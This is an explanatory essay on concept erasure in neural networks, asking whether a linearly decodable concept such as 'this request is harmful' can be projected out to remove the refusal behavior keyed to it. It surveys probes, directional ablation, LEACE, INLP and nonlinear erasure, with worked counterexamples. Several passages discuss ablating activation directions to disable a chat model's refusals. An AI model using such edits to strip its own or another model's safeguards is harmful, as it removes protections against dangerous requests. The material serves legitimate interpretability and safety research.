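# Whether linear decodability of a concept implies linear removability of the behavior keyed to it

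## Reading a concept, erasing it and removing the behavior

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its output from them layer by layer. Researchers can often predict a concept from these activations with a simple linear classifier, even when nobody designed the network to represent that concept. If the classifier beats a stated baseline, the concept is linearly decodable. Such results have encouraged the hope that researchers can also remove a decodable concept with a linear tool, and thereby stop the behavior that depends on it.

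A company trains a chat model to refuse harmful requests. The model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent but explains how to make a sponge cake. The concept is "this request is harmful", and refusal is the behavior keyed to it, meaning that the model refuses or complies depending on whether the concept is present. Suppose an engineer finds that a linear classifier can separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly using the activations halfway through the model. Would deleting one direction from those activations then stop the refusals? If so, anyone with a copy of the model's weights could remove its safeguards, and a developer could use the same method to remove an unwanted behavior.

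### Activations, probes and edits

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector of activations for each one, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer takes its input from the stream through one linear projection and adds its result back through another. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so different layers can keep different information in different subspaces. This structure suits linear tools, but the computation between a layer's input and output projections is generally nonlinear,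 which causes much of the trouble with linear edits.

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regressor fitted to a model's frozen activations. To build one for harmfulness, a researcher runs the model on labeled requests, stores the activation h at one layer for each, and trains only the probe. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, write a classification probe as p(y | h) = softmax(W(h − h̄) + b), where h̄ is the average activation. For a yes-or-no concept, this reduces to labeling a request harmful when h·w exceeds a cutoff, where w is a single weight vector.

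A cruder way to get a direction is to subtract the average activation over harmless requests from the average over harmful ones. This mean-difference direction need not point the same way as the probe. Suppose two-dimensional activations carry harmfulness c, which is 0 or 1, along the vector (1, 0), and the request's formality n, which is unrelated to harmfulness, along (1, 1). Then h = (c + n, n). The mean difference is (1, 0), because formality has the same average in both groups and cancels. The ideal probe is (1, −1), because (c + n) − n = c for any n. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) draws the same distinction between the vector that represents a feature and the vector that recovers it. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, make the point more generally. If a matrix A changes the coordinates of the activation space,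 a mean difference v becomes Av, while probe weights w become A^(−T)w. The two are therefore different kinds of mathematical object, even though a computer stores both as a list of d numbers.

Two edits recur in this research. Steering adds a direction to the activation, h' = h + αv, with α setting the strength. Directional ablation removes the component along a direction:

h' = h − (h·w)w, where w has length 1.

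The product h·w measures how far the activation extends along w. The formula subtracts that much, so h'·w = 0 for every input. To remove a subspace, a researcher does the same for each of several perpendicular directions.

In the two-dimensional example, ablating the probe's direction turns (c + n, n) into (n + c/2, n + c/2). The probe then returns zero for every request, but harmfulness is still present, mixed with formality, and a new probe will find it if formality varies little. Ablating the mean difference leaves (0, n), which carries no information about c as long as formality and harmfulness are independent. An instruction to project out a concept therefore has to specify which direction to use.

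### Four separate claims

Discussions of linear directions tend to slide between four claims.

| Claim | What it means for the model that declines harmful requests | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is readable | A linear probe can tell harmful requests from harmless ones | Score the probe on new requests |
| An edit erases it | After the edit, no linear probe beats a constant guess (linear erasure, which has a formal definition in terms of convex losses) | Train a new probe on the edited activations, the refit test |
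| The model uses it | The model refuses because of what these activations carry about harm | Change that content and watch the output |
| The behavior is linearly removable | Projecting out a few dimensions ends the influence of harm on refusal, and other abilities survive | Compare refusals on harmful and harmless requests, then test unrelated skills |

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) logically distinguish the claim that a concept can be read from a model ("representation formation") from the claim that the model uses it ("representation use"). They argue that either claim is meaningful only for a particular model, layer, dataset and definition of the concept. The definition can matter a lot. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes were only 62 to 75 percent accurate at telling black discs from white ones,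 but reached 99 percent when the labels were "mine" and "yours".

Ablating a probe's own direction can leave the concept decodable. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), Jiang trained new probes after such ablations and found that they recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. Even a successful erasure does not guarantee that the model's behavior will change. Information about harm may survive in a nonlinear form that a later layer can use, or it may reach the output through other tokens and layers that the edit did not touch.

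Removability requires more than an end to refusals, since an edit that reduces the model to gibberish also ends them. Ending a behavior is also different from ending its dependence on a concept. Suppose harmless requests give h·w = 3, harmful ones give 5, and the model refuses above 4. Ablation sets h·w to 0 for every request, so the model never refuses. If harmless requests instead give 5, harmful ones give 3, and the model complies only above 4, the same ablation makes it refuse every request. In both cases, harmfulness no longer affects whether the model refuses. A researcher who measures refusals only on harmful requests would miss the second edit's effect, because the model already refused those requests before the edit.

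### Information that a model carries but does not use

A probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with the model. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a good score shows that the activations encode a property or only that the probe has learned the task on its own. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe has to memorize them word by word. They call the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task selectivity.

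They tested this on ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, with part-of-speech tagging as the real task. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on real tags and 71.2 percent on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on real tags, but the more flexible one did nearly as well on random tags. The linear probe was more selective, although 71.2 percent on random tags still reflects a lot of memorization. A harmfulness probe might likewise be detecting the words "bomb" and "poison" rather than harmfulness. Wang and colleagues now measure decodability by selectivity instead of raw accuracy.

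*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that the probe alone is responsible for learning random labels, since the labels may be recoverable from the representation. It reports that a probing method scored 74.48 percent on random part-of-speech tags, even though another of the paper's tests had ranked the method as highly selective.

Even a perfectly selective probe does not show whether a model uses the concept. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the encoders only on past-tense sentences, which made tense useless for the task. They then probed the encoders for tense on sentences that varied in tense. The probe's accuracy was 82.79 percent on one recurrent encoder trained only on the past tense and 82.93 percent on a counterpart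 trained on the same amount of mixed-tense data, with chance at 50 percent. The words that indicated tense did not overlap between the probe's training and test sentences, so memorized words cannot explain the result.

Part of the explanation is the word embeddings, which the encoders inherited from earlier training on other text. When the same type of encoder started with random embeddings and was trained on the full data, tense accuracy fell to 61.4 percent, still above chance. These were small, pre-transformer encoders and the probe had a hidden layer, so the figures do not carry over directly to linear probes on today's models, though the mechanism probably does. Learning what harmful text looks like helps a language model predict the next word, so a harmfulness probe could well succeed on a model that has not been trained to refuse anything.

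If a model doesn't use a concept, projecting it out removes no behavior, because no behavior depends on it. But the chat model that refuses harmful requests must use some information about harm, since its behavior varies with harmfulness. Its refusals may still not depend on the information the probe found.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Only an intervention can settle that doubt. Removal tests necessity, because if the model still refuses harmful requests after the edit, refusal did not need what the edit removed. If adding a direction makes the model refuse the cake recipe, that direction is sufficient to produce refusal in that setting. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) describes ablation, concept erasure and steering in one causal language, in which a hard intervention replaces the mechanism that sets a variable with a constant. Directional ablation is a hard intervention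 that sets the activation's coordinate along w to 0 for every request, whereas steering keeps the mechanism and shifts its result.

A direction can pass either test and fail the other. If the model has two routes to refusal, strongly activating one may trigger refusal, but removing it leaves the other working. The model might also refuse only when a text is both harmful and a request addressed to it. Removing the harm signal then ends refusal, but adding it to a passage that contains no request does not cause refusal.

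Researchers often run two tests with a single vector, adding it to activations and projecting it out. Yao and colleagues discuss a study in which Arditi and colleagues did this with a mean-difference vector and took the success of both edits as evidence that refusal can depend on one direction. Yao and colleagues do not dispute either edit, but they object that the conclusion treats the two results as if they concerned the same object. They argue that the vector's length matters when it is added but not when it is projected out, so the first result concerns the vector and the second only its direction.

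Jiang further objects that the usual removal test, which ablates one direction, shows only whether the model is fragile to the loss of that coordinate. A researcher can test whether the model needs the *concept* only once the concept itself is unavailable. A large drop in performance after an ablation that leaves the concept readable is therefore evidence only about the coordinate.

### The linear representation hypothesis

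Most of this work relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that had used the phrase by December 2025, up from five at the end of 2022, and found that a large share of the work they surveyed uses the hypothesis as a working assumption to justify linear methods. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives a typical statement, in which projection onto a concept's direction measures the concept's strength, "enabling both detection and manipulation". The claim about manipulation is separate from the claim about detection and needs its own argument.

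Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, supplied one for a special case. The reading form of the hypothesis, which they call "measurement", is that a linear probe can give the probability of a concept's value. The intervention form is that adding a suitable vector changes the concept without changing other concepts. They study the last step of a language model, where a vector λ stands for the context, a vector γ(y) stands for each candidate next word y, and the probability of y is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)).

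In the choice between "king" and "queen", the log-odds of "queen" are λ·(γ("queen") − γ("king")). If the differences for all such male-female pairs point in a common direction g, the log-odds equal a positive number times λ·g. This is the reading form, with g as a linear probe. The vector to add is in general different, and Park and colleagues call it the embedding representation. Its product with g is positive, and its product with the corresponding direction of every concept that can vary independently, such as capitalization, is zero. Adding it therefore raises the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "King" over "king". Park and colleagues connect the two vectors through a special inner product, which they estimate from the spread of the word vectors. In tests on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, 26 of 27 concepts showed the common direction that the theory requires,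 at least approximately, and adding the computed vector to the context "Long live the" made "queen" overtake "king" as the most likely next word.

So being able to read the concept does make it possible to intervene on it here, and the same formula shows what projection would do. Ablating g makes λ·g zero, which fixes the odds of "king" and "queen" at one to one in every context, so the choice between them no longer depends on gender. Ablation also shifts the odds for any other concept whose direction is not perpendicular to g. Subtracting just enough of the embedding representation to bring λ·g to zero avoids this side effect.

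This setting is about as favorable as possible. Only a linear map and a softmax stand between the edit and the output, there is no second route to the output, and g comes from the model's own word vectors. A fitted probe is less clean because it can absorb correlations in the data. Park and colleagues note that if French text were mostly about men, a probe for language could pick up gender as well. They also say that they do not address the activations of intermediate layers, but Lee and colleagues point out that experiments usually find the clearest linear structure and the most effective steering in those layers. One study in their survey covered several behaviors, including refusal, and found that probing and steering worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. An edit at that layer passes through thirteen more layers of nonlinear computation before it reaches the output.

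## What theorems on linear erasure guarantee

The best argument for inferring removability from decodability is a theorem about linear erasure, proved in *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023). Whenever a linear probe can decode a concept, one small linear edit can prevent every linear probe from decoding it, including probes that nobody has trained yet. For a yes-or-no concept such as harmfulness, the edit removes one direction out of hundreds or thousands. The paper also gives a formula for the edit.

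### Equal class means

Suppose a concept has k classes, such as harmful and harmless requests, where k = 2. A linear predictor turns the activation h into one score per class, b + Wh, and a loss function measures how far the scores are from the true class. The theorem covers every loss that is convex in the scores, meaning that the loss of an average score is never higher than the average of the losses. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, are convex, but the error rate is not.

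A concept is linearly erased if no linear predictor of it beats the best constant guess under any convex loss. Researchers call this linear guardedness. It provably holds exactly when the average activation is the same in every class, or equivalently, when every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with every class label.

The proof in one direction starts with any linear predictor and replaces each activation with the average of its class. Because the loss is convex, this can't raise the average loss. If all the class averages are equal, the predictor now returns the same scores for every input, so no linear predictor has a lower average loss than the best constant guess.

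For the other direction, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights, taken at the best constant guess, is minus the covariance between the activation and the labels. If any covariance is nonzero, some small change to the weights lowers the loss, so the constant guess was not the best linear predictor.

*LEACE* gives another equivalent condition for linear erasure, which is that every linear function of the edited activation has the same average in every class. If the chat model computed a refusal score as a linear function of that activation, the score would have the same average for prompts about nerve agents and prompts about sponge cakes.

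### The smallest edit that works

Let C be the matrix of covariances between the d coordinates of the activation h and the k class labels. An edit r(h) = Ph + b changes C to PC, so it erases the concept exactly when PC = 0. Column j of C is the probability of class j times the difference between that class's mean activation and the overall mean. The k columns sum to zero, so at most k − 1 of them are independent, and deleting k − 1 directions is always enough. With two classes, the single direction is the difference between the class means.

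Ablating the mean-difference direction therefore always achieves linear erasure of a two-class concept. Many other matrices also satisfy PC = 0, and the LEACE edit is the one that changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance:

r(h) = h − W⁺QW(h − μ)

The factors apply from right to left. Subtracting μ, the average activation, centers the data. W then whitens it, rescaling the space so that the activations vary equally in every direction. Q projects orthogonally onto the whitened directions that covary with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. The result is the part of the activation that carries linear information about the concept, which the formula subtracts from h.

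With two classes, and a covariance matrix S that has an inverse, the formula simplifies to

r(h) = h − δ · [δᵀS⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀS⁻¹δ],

where δ is the mean difference. The fraction measures the activation along S⁻¹δ, which is the direction of the least-squares probe. The edit then subtracts along δ. So it uses the probe's direction to measure the concept and the mean difference to remove it, whereas directional ablation uses one direction for both jobs.

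The earlier example h = (c + n, n), where c is harmfulness and n is formality, shows the difference. Ablating the mean difference (1, 0) leaves (0, n), which erases harmfulness but also removes formality from the first coordinate. The LEACE edit measures harmfulness with (1, −1) and subtracts it along (1, 0). This leaves (n + c̄, n), where c̄ is the average of c, so formality remains in both coordinates. *LEACE* works through the same case with the coordinates swapped and values of −1 and 1, and finds a mean squared change of 1 for its own edit and 2 for the orthogonal projection.

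Because the LEACE edit is not an orthogonal projection, it can lengthen some activations. When its inventors applied it at every layer of language models, the activations of some models grew without limit at particular layers. They fixed this by blending the edit with an orthogonal projection. The blend still erases the concept because PC = 0 for both the edit and the projection.

Changing the activations as little as possible is only a proxy for preserving what the model needs. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, propose SPLICE, an edit that erases one concept and leaves the activations' covariance with a second label unchanged. For example, an employer might want to erase gender from the representation of a CV while preserving profession. SPLICE works only if gender and profession have no direction in common after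 whitening. If the two labels covary with the same direction, no linear edit can erase one and preserve the other.

Holstege and colleagues also prove that all projections that delete the same directions lead to identical predictions if a new linear classifier is trained on the edited activations without any penalty on large weights. This is because training fits the classifier to whatever is left. The choice among these edits does matter when the model is frozen, as it is when someone tries to remove a behavior from an existing language model, because its weights are not refitted after the edit.

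### Which direction to project out

Linear erasure is always possible, but projecting out a good probe may not achieve it. For example, if the activation is h = (y, y), where y is 0 for harmless requests and 1 for harmful ones, the probe w = (1, 0) uses only the first coordinate and classifies every request correctly. Projecting out w leaves (0, y), and a new probe that uses the second coordinate also classifies every request correctly.

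The mean difference is (1, 1). Its unit vector is u = (1, 1)/√2, so h·u = √2·y and the ablation gives

(y, y) − √2·y · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 0).

Ablating the mean difference leaves nothing for any probe, linear or nonlinear, to recover. The covariance condition distinguishes this edit from ablating the first coordinate, without any retraining. The covariance of h with y is a multiple of (1, 1). Ablating the first coordinate changes it to a nonzero multiple of (0, 1), while ablating the mean difference changes it to (0, 0).

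Any weights (a, b) with a + b = 1 recover y perfectly here, so perfect accuracy is little help in choosing which direction to delete. A penalty on large weights would favor (½, ½), the shortest of these, which points along the mean difference. That coincidence depends on the data having no other structure, so it fails in the example with formality.

### Iterative nullspace projection

A researcher can also keep deleting probes until none works. This is iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, which was a standard method before the closed formulas:

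1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Project the activations onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors on which its weights give zero.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations.
4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than always naming the most common class.

On h = (y, y), the first classifier might use only the first coordinate and the second classifier only the other. INLP then needs two rounds and deletes two directions, although deleting one would be enough. The extra deletion does harm when the activation also carries other information. Suppose h = (y + m, y − m), where m is small and unrelated to harmfulness. Deleting both coordinates destroys m along with y, but ablating the mean difference leaves (m, −m).

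INLP can delete far more directions than necessary in a real model. *LEACE* reports an experiment on BERT, a language model with 768-dimensional activations, in which the concept was part of speech, with 18 classes. INLP deleted 18 directions per round, and after 20 rounds and 360 directions, a new classifier could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common class. The LEACE edit deleted 17 directions. If a model behaves differently after losing 360 directions, the change may come from losing the concept or from losing other information.

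### Accuracy above chance after perfect erasure

Linear erasure is a statement about convex losses, and it is weaker than it sounds. Suppose the edited activations have a single coordinate, with these values for six requests:

| Class | Scores | Average | Average of squares | Average of cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −1, −1, 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Harmful | 1, 1, −2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The averages are equal, so the concept is linearly erased. But a rule that labels every positive score harmful classifies four of the six correctly, while a constant guess gets three.

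Cross-entropy does not reveal this because it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A logistic probe that multiplies the score by 0.5 has an average loss of 0.754, worse than the 0.693 of a coin flip. Compared with the coin flip, the probe lowers the loss slightly on the four scores near zero and raises it more on the two far from zero. The loss is lowest when the multiplier is exactly zero, so a researcher who fits the probe by minimizing the loss will find nothing to decode.

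The threshold can be even more accurate when the scores have longer tails. If the harmless class has 99 scores of −1 and one score of 99, and the harmful class has the same scores with the signs reversed, both averages are still zero, but the threshold at zero is now right 99 percent of the time. Equal averages allow a linear classifier any accuracy short of 100 percent. They rule out a perfect one because a boundary with all of one class on each side would also separate the averages.

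Real activations may be much better behaved than these examples. *LEACE* reports that the accuracy of a new logistic probe fell to chance after gender was erased from BERT's representations of short biographies. But this was measured on one dataset, and the theorem does not guarantee it.

### When the next step is a classifier

A model's behavior usually comes from a decision, such as which word to print, and a decision is not a linear function of the scores. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2023) ask whether such a decision can reveal an erased concept. They study log-linear classifiers, which turn linear scores into probabilities and then choose the most probable class. For example, they ask whether a sentiment classifier's predictions could still reveal gender if the classifier was trained on activations with gender erased.

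For binary decisions, they prove that the leak is bounded. If no classifier in a certain family can extract ε or more information about the concept from the edited activations, then none can extract ε or more from the decision. The theorem assumes that the concept is also binary and that no activation lies exactly on the decision boundary. The family contains only "discretized" classifiers, which report just two levels of confidence, one on each side of a linear boundary.

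The proof is that anyone who sees only a yes-or-no decision can copy it, reverse it or ignore it. Each of these is a discretized linear classifier on the original activations, so the decision can't reveal anything that classifiers in this family couldn't already extract from the activations.

The six scores show why the theorem's restriction to discretized classifiers matters. The concept is binary, the threshold at zero gives a binary decision, and no score equals zero. The scores are perfectly erased for ordinary logistic probes, yet the decision still carries about 0.08 bits of information about harmfulness. Without the restriction, the scores would be a counterexample to the theorem. But they are not erased for discretized classifiers, because one that assigns a probability of two-thirds to whichever side the threshold picks has an average loss of 0.637, better than the coin flip's 0.693.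 Someone who has applied the LEACE edit cannot assume that the binary guarantee holds.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove a second result, stated in terms of accuracy, that fits this case better. Suppose the two classes are equally common and every linear classifier's accuracy is less than ε above one half. Then, for any linear two-way decision, the differences between the classes in the rate of each outcome add up to at most 4ε. For the six scores, the best accuracy is two-thirds, so the bound is essentially 4 × 1/6 = 2/3. The threshold labels one-third of harmless requests and two-thirds of harmful ones positive, a gap of 1/3 for each outcome and 2/3 in total, which matches the bound. The result also means that a low loss is the wrong thing to check when the concern is a two-way decision, and that the refit test should report accuracy as well.

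The protection can fail completely when there are more than two outcomes. If harmful requests lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and harmless ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both classes average to (0, 0), so the concept is linearly erased. In this example, no linear classifier can separate the classes either. But a four-way classifier with one set of weights pointing into each quadrant can identify every request's quadrant, which determines its class. Ravfogel and colleagues extend this to any arrangement in which linear boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain a single class. A log-linear classifier with as many outputs as regions can then reveal almost the whole concept.

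They tested this on BERT's representations of biographies, after erasing gender with a projection trained against a linear adversary. Classifiers with four to eight outputs recovered gender perfectly, but the researchers had trained them to leak it through arbitrary labels. The result therefore shows only that a classifier can recover gender after erasure, and doesn't show that ordinary classifiers do. Two-way classifiers trained to predict professions leaked very little information about gender.

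The result matters for language models because their last step is a log-linear classifier with one output for every token in the vocabulary. The scores are linear, and after erasure their averages don't depend on the concept, but which token scores highest can still depend on it. This contradicts an earlier argument that the last step could not recover an erased concept because it is linear.

### Erasing a concept from nonlinear readers

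Erasure can also aim to hide the concept from nonlinear probes. One method uses a kernel, a similarity function that computes the dot product of two data points after a nonlinear transformation. A linear edit in the transformed space corresponds to a nonlinear edit of the original activations.

In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to gender in GloVe word vectors. They deleted one direction in the transformed space, then trained a small network to produce ordinary word vectors that matched the edited ones. Before the edit, every kind of probe they tried predicted gender with over 99 percent accuracy. Afterward, probes that used the same kernel and settings as the edit averaged 59 percent for polynomial kernels and 69 percent for Gaussian ones.

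The protection did not extend to other nonlinear probes. A polynomial probe with different settings was 98 percent accurate, and a network with one hidden layer reached 97 percent whichever kernel the edit had used.

Ravfogel and colleagues explain that each kernel, and each setting of a kernel, implies a different transformation. Deleting the features that separate the classes under one transformation need not delete those that separate them under another. In the six-score example, the score and its square have the same averages in both classes, so by the theorem a probe given only those two features can do no better than a constant guess. The cube averages 2 for the harmless scores and −2 for the harmful ones. A probe that also has the cube can separate the classes, because s³ − 2.5s is positive for all three harmless scores and negative for all three harmful ones.

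In principle a Gaussian kernel should avoid the problem. It captures every feature of a distribution, so if the two classes have the same average after its transformation, they have the same distribution and no probe of any kind can tell them apart. The edit to GloVe did not achieve this, and even the matching Gaussian probe still scored well above chance. The edit removed one direction from a 1,024-dimensional approximation and relied on a trained network to map the result back to word vectors.

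Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, try to equalize the class distributions directly. Their method, LEOPARD, learns an orthogonal projection that minimizes a Gaussian-kernel distance between them. A "cascaded" version first applies an orthogonal form of the LEACE edit. The researcher chooses how many dimensions to keep, then tests the result with nonlinear probes.

| Dataset and erased concept | Method | Accuracy on the concept, before → after (chance) | Accuracy on another task, before → after |
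|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, gender | LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 99.4 → 55.9 (53.5) | Profession: 80.0 → 65.5 |
| Biographies, gender | LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 99.4 → 54.1 (53.5) | Profession: 80.0 → 54.1 |
| Biographies, gender | KRaM | 99.4 → 56.4 (53.5) | Profession: 80.0 → 51.4 |
| Tweets, race as marked by dialect | LEOPARD, 15 dimensions kept | 88.0 → 57.2 (50.0) | Sentiment: 75.8 → 70.2 |
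| Tweets, race as marked by dialect | KRaM | 88.0 → 53.7 (50.0) | Sentiment: 75.8 → 73.9 |

The LEOPARD rows are for the cascaded version, and KRaM is an earlier method that trains a nonlinear network to do the erasing. These results are a real advance on the kernel experiments, since nonlinear probes now fall close to chance. On the biographies, though, LEOPARD kept only 50 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and the accuracy of profession prediction fell by almost 26 percentage points. It therefore did not remove just a small subspace and leave other abilities intact. Part of the loss may be unavoidable, because gender and profession are correlated in the data. On the tweets, KRaM did better, with a loss of about two points in sentiment prediction.

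Chance-level accuracy is also evidence only about the probes tried, and other probes might still recover the concept. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear probe without serious damage, unless the method uses detailed knowledge of how the data were generated. In the worst case, the activations carry the concept in encrypted form, so a probe with the key could recover it but an erasure method without the key could not find it.

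### Turning a direction down

Some edits shrink a direction instead of deleting it. A soft filter of this kind might be

h' = h − 0.99(h·w)w,

which leaves 1 percent of the component along w. It erases nothing. Anyone can restore the original by multiplying that component by 100, and a linear probe can do the same by making its weight along w 100 times larger. The covariance condition gives the same answer, because an invertible matrix P satisfies PC = 0 only if C was zero to begin with.

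The filter can still change what a frozen model does. In the earlier example, harmless requests gave h·w = 3, harmful ones gave 5, and the model refused above 4. After the filter, the values are 0.03 and 0.05, so the model never refuses, but a new probe with a cutoff of 0.04 separates the requests as well as before. A researcher therefore cannot tell from a drop in refusals whether the concept is gone. The refit test can also mislead if the new probe is penalized for large weights, because it would need a very large weight to separate the requests and may miss a concept that is still present.

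Saillenfest and Lemberger raise this objection against KRaM and a related method, both of which learn invertible functions that only come close to losing information during training. An orthogonal projection that deletes at least one direction is not invertible, so the component it deletes is gone.

### What later layers can do with the remainder

A deep network processes the edited activation through attention and layers of thresholds, which are nonlinear. Linear erasure guarantees that the first linear map applied to the activation gives the same average output for every class, but the next nonlinear step may not. For example, a layer that computed something like s³ from the six scores would produce class averages of 2 and −2, making the concept linearly decodable again one layer later. This is one reason to erase a concept at every layer. *LEACE* proposes working from the first layer to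 the last and fitting each edit to activations already changed by the earlier edits, because edits fitted separately to the unedited model may leave some of the concept behind.

Linear erasure is enough to remove a concept when the activations in each class follow a normal distribution and the distributions differ only in their averages. Making the averages equal then makes the distributions identical, so the edited activation is independent of the concept, and no later computation on that activation alone can recover the concept. The more the classes also differ in spread or shape, the more information about the concept remains for a nonlinear layer to use. Even when the classes differ only in their averages, the guarantee holds only for the distribution of text used to compute those averages. New kinds of requests may have different averages, and therefore a harm signal that the edit does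 not remove.

On the other hand, a frozen network's later layers were trained on the original activations and, unlike a newly trained probe, cannot adapt to the edit. They may not respond to whatever information about harmfulness remains, in which case the model stops refusing even though a nonlinear probe can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The theorems do not determine whether refusal persists in a given model, because that depends on what its later layers compute.

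## Constructed networks with nonlinear gates and superposed features

In a network with only two activations, we can work out by hand how a projection affects the later layers. After the projection, such a network can meet the condition for linear erasure exactly and still behave as it did before.

### A behavior that survives erasure

Let c be 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, with both equally common. The first activation is h₁ = c. The second, h₂, is 0 for a harmless request and either +2 or −2, with equal probability, for a harmful one. The model refuses when this score is positive:

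ReLU(h₂ − 1) + ReLU(−h₂ − 1)

ReLU(x) equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. A linear probe decodes harmfulness perfectly from h₁, and the mean difference is (1, 0), so the obvious edit is to project out the first coordinate.

| Request | Activation before | Activation after | Refusal score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (1, 2) | (0, 2) | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Harmful | (1, −2) | (0, −2) | 0 + 1 = 1 |
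| Harmless | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The average activation is now (0, 0) in both classes, so the edit has linearly erased harmfulness, but the refusal score still equals c for every request. A new logistic probe would do no better than chance, although a cutoff at h₂ = 1 classifies 75 percent of requests correctly. A probe given h₂² would classify them all correctly, because h₂² = 4c.

The score never depended on h₁, a copy of the concept that the model carries but does not use. A researcher who looks only at probes cannot notice this. The probe is perfect before the edit and useless after it, so the edit appears to have succeeded.

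The behavior is linearly removable. Projecting out h₂ as well makes the score 0 for every request and removes two dimensions in total. So the example shows that projecting out a direction that decodes a concept need not remove the behavior, but it does not show that every small projection fails. A researcher would have to examine the weights of the refusal score to find h₂, because the labeled classes have the same mean along it.

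The same reasoning applies to any single layer. If a layer takes its input through k weight vectors, projecting out all k of them stops the activation from affecting that layer. Some projection therefore always works, though it may have to delete everything. Linear removability can still fail, because it also requires that the subspace be small and that other abilities survive.

A small change to the example makes the surviving signal easier to find. Suppose the sign of h₂ depends on language, with +2 for harmful requests in English and −2 for harmful requests in French. If the two languages are equally common among harmful requests, harmful and harmless requests still have the same overall averages. But among English requests, h₂ is 2 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, so a linear probe fitted to English separates them perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) draws this distinction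 between erasing a concept over a whole dataset and erasing it within each group of a task.

### A projection that leaves the behavior switched on

Suppose a single activation is +1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, and the model refuses when the activation exceeds −0.5. Before any edit, the model refuses exactly the harmful requests. Directional ablation sets the activation to 0 for every request. Since 0 is greater than −0.5, the model then refuses every request, including the harmless ones.

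The cause is the constant that the edit leaves behind. Zero has no special meaning to a threshold at −0.5.

The LEACE edit leaves a different constant because it replaces this activation with its average. If a fraction p of the requests used to fit the edit are harmful, the average is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which exceeds −0.5 when p is more than a quarter. Fitting the edit on a balanced dataset gives an average of 0 and a model that always refuses, while fitting it on data with 10 percent harmful requests gives −0.8 and a model that never refuses. Both edits satisfy the same theorem and leave no information on that coordinate for a probe to decode.

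### Nonlinear codes in trained networks

Both examples use weights chosen by hand to make a point. Training need not produce such arrangements, and the evidence that it does is patchy.

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a clear case of non-linear representation in gated recurrent units (GRUs), which process one token at a time and carry a single state vector forward. The networks had to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and repeat them in order. The smallest networks, with 48 and 64 dimensions, stored each token's position in the size of its representation instead of the direction.

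For example, in a two-symbol version, the symbols are a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), and the network adds the first token at full size and the second at a tenth of that size.

| Sequence | State |
|---|---|
| bb | (0, 1.1) |
| ba | (0.1, 1) |
| ab | (1, 0.1) |
| aa | (1.1, 0) |

The larger coordinate gives the first token. The network outputs that token, subtracts it from the state, and finds the second token in what is left. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because each step peels off a layer.

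The four states lie on one straight line, and the second token alternates along it in the order b, a, b, a, so no linear classifier can separate the sequences that end in a from those that end in b. The average states of the two groups still differ slightly, by (−0.1, 0.1). Projecting out that direction moves all four states to (0.55, 0.55), which erases the first token as well as the second.

To test for a linear code in the trained networks, Csordás and colleagues searched for a separate subspace for each position, then checked whether swapping its contents between two sequences swapped the corresponding tokens in the output. The swap worked 91 percent of the time in networks with 512 dimensions and 100 percent in those with 1,024, but almost never in those with 48 or 64. The search method probably did not cause these failures, because it found linear subspaces in networks of the same size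 that had learned a variant of the task. For the small networks, Csordás and colleagues instead learned a vector for each symbol and added the difference between two symbols' vectors, scaled according to position. This edit changed the chosen token correctly in 83 and 87 percent of cases.

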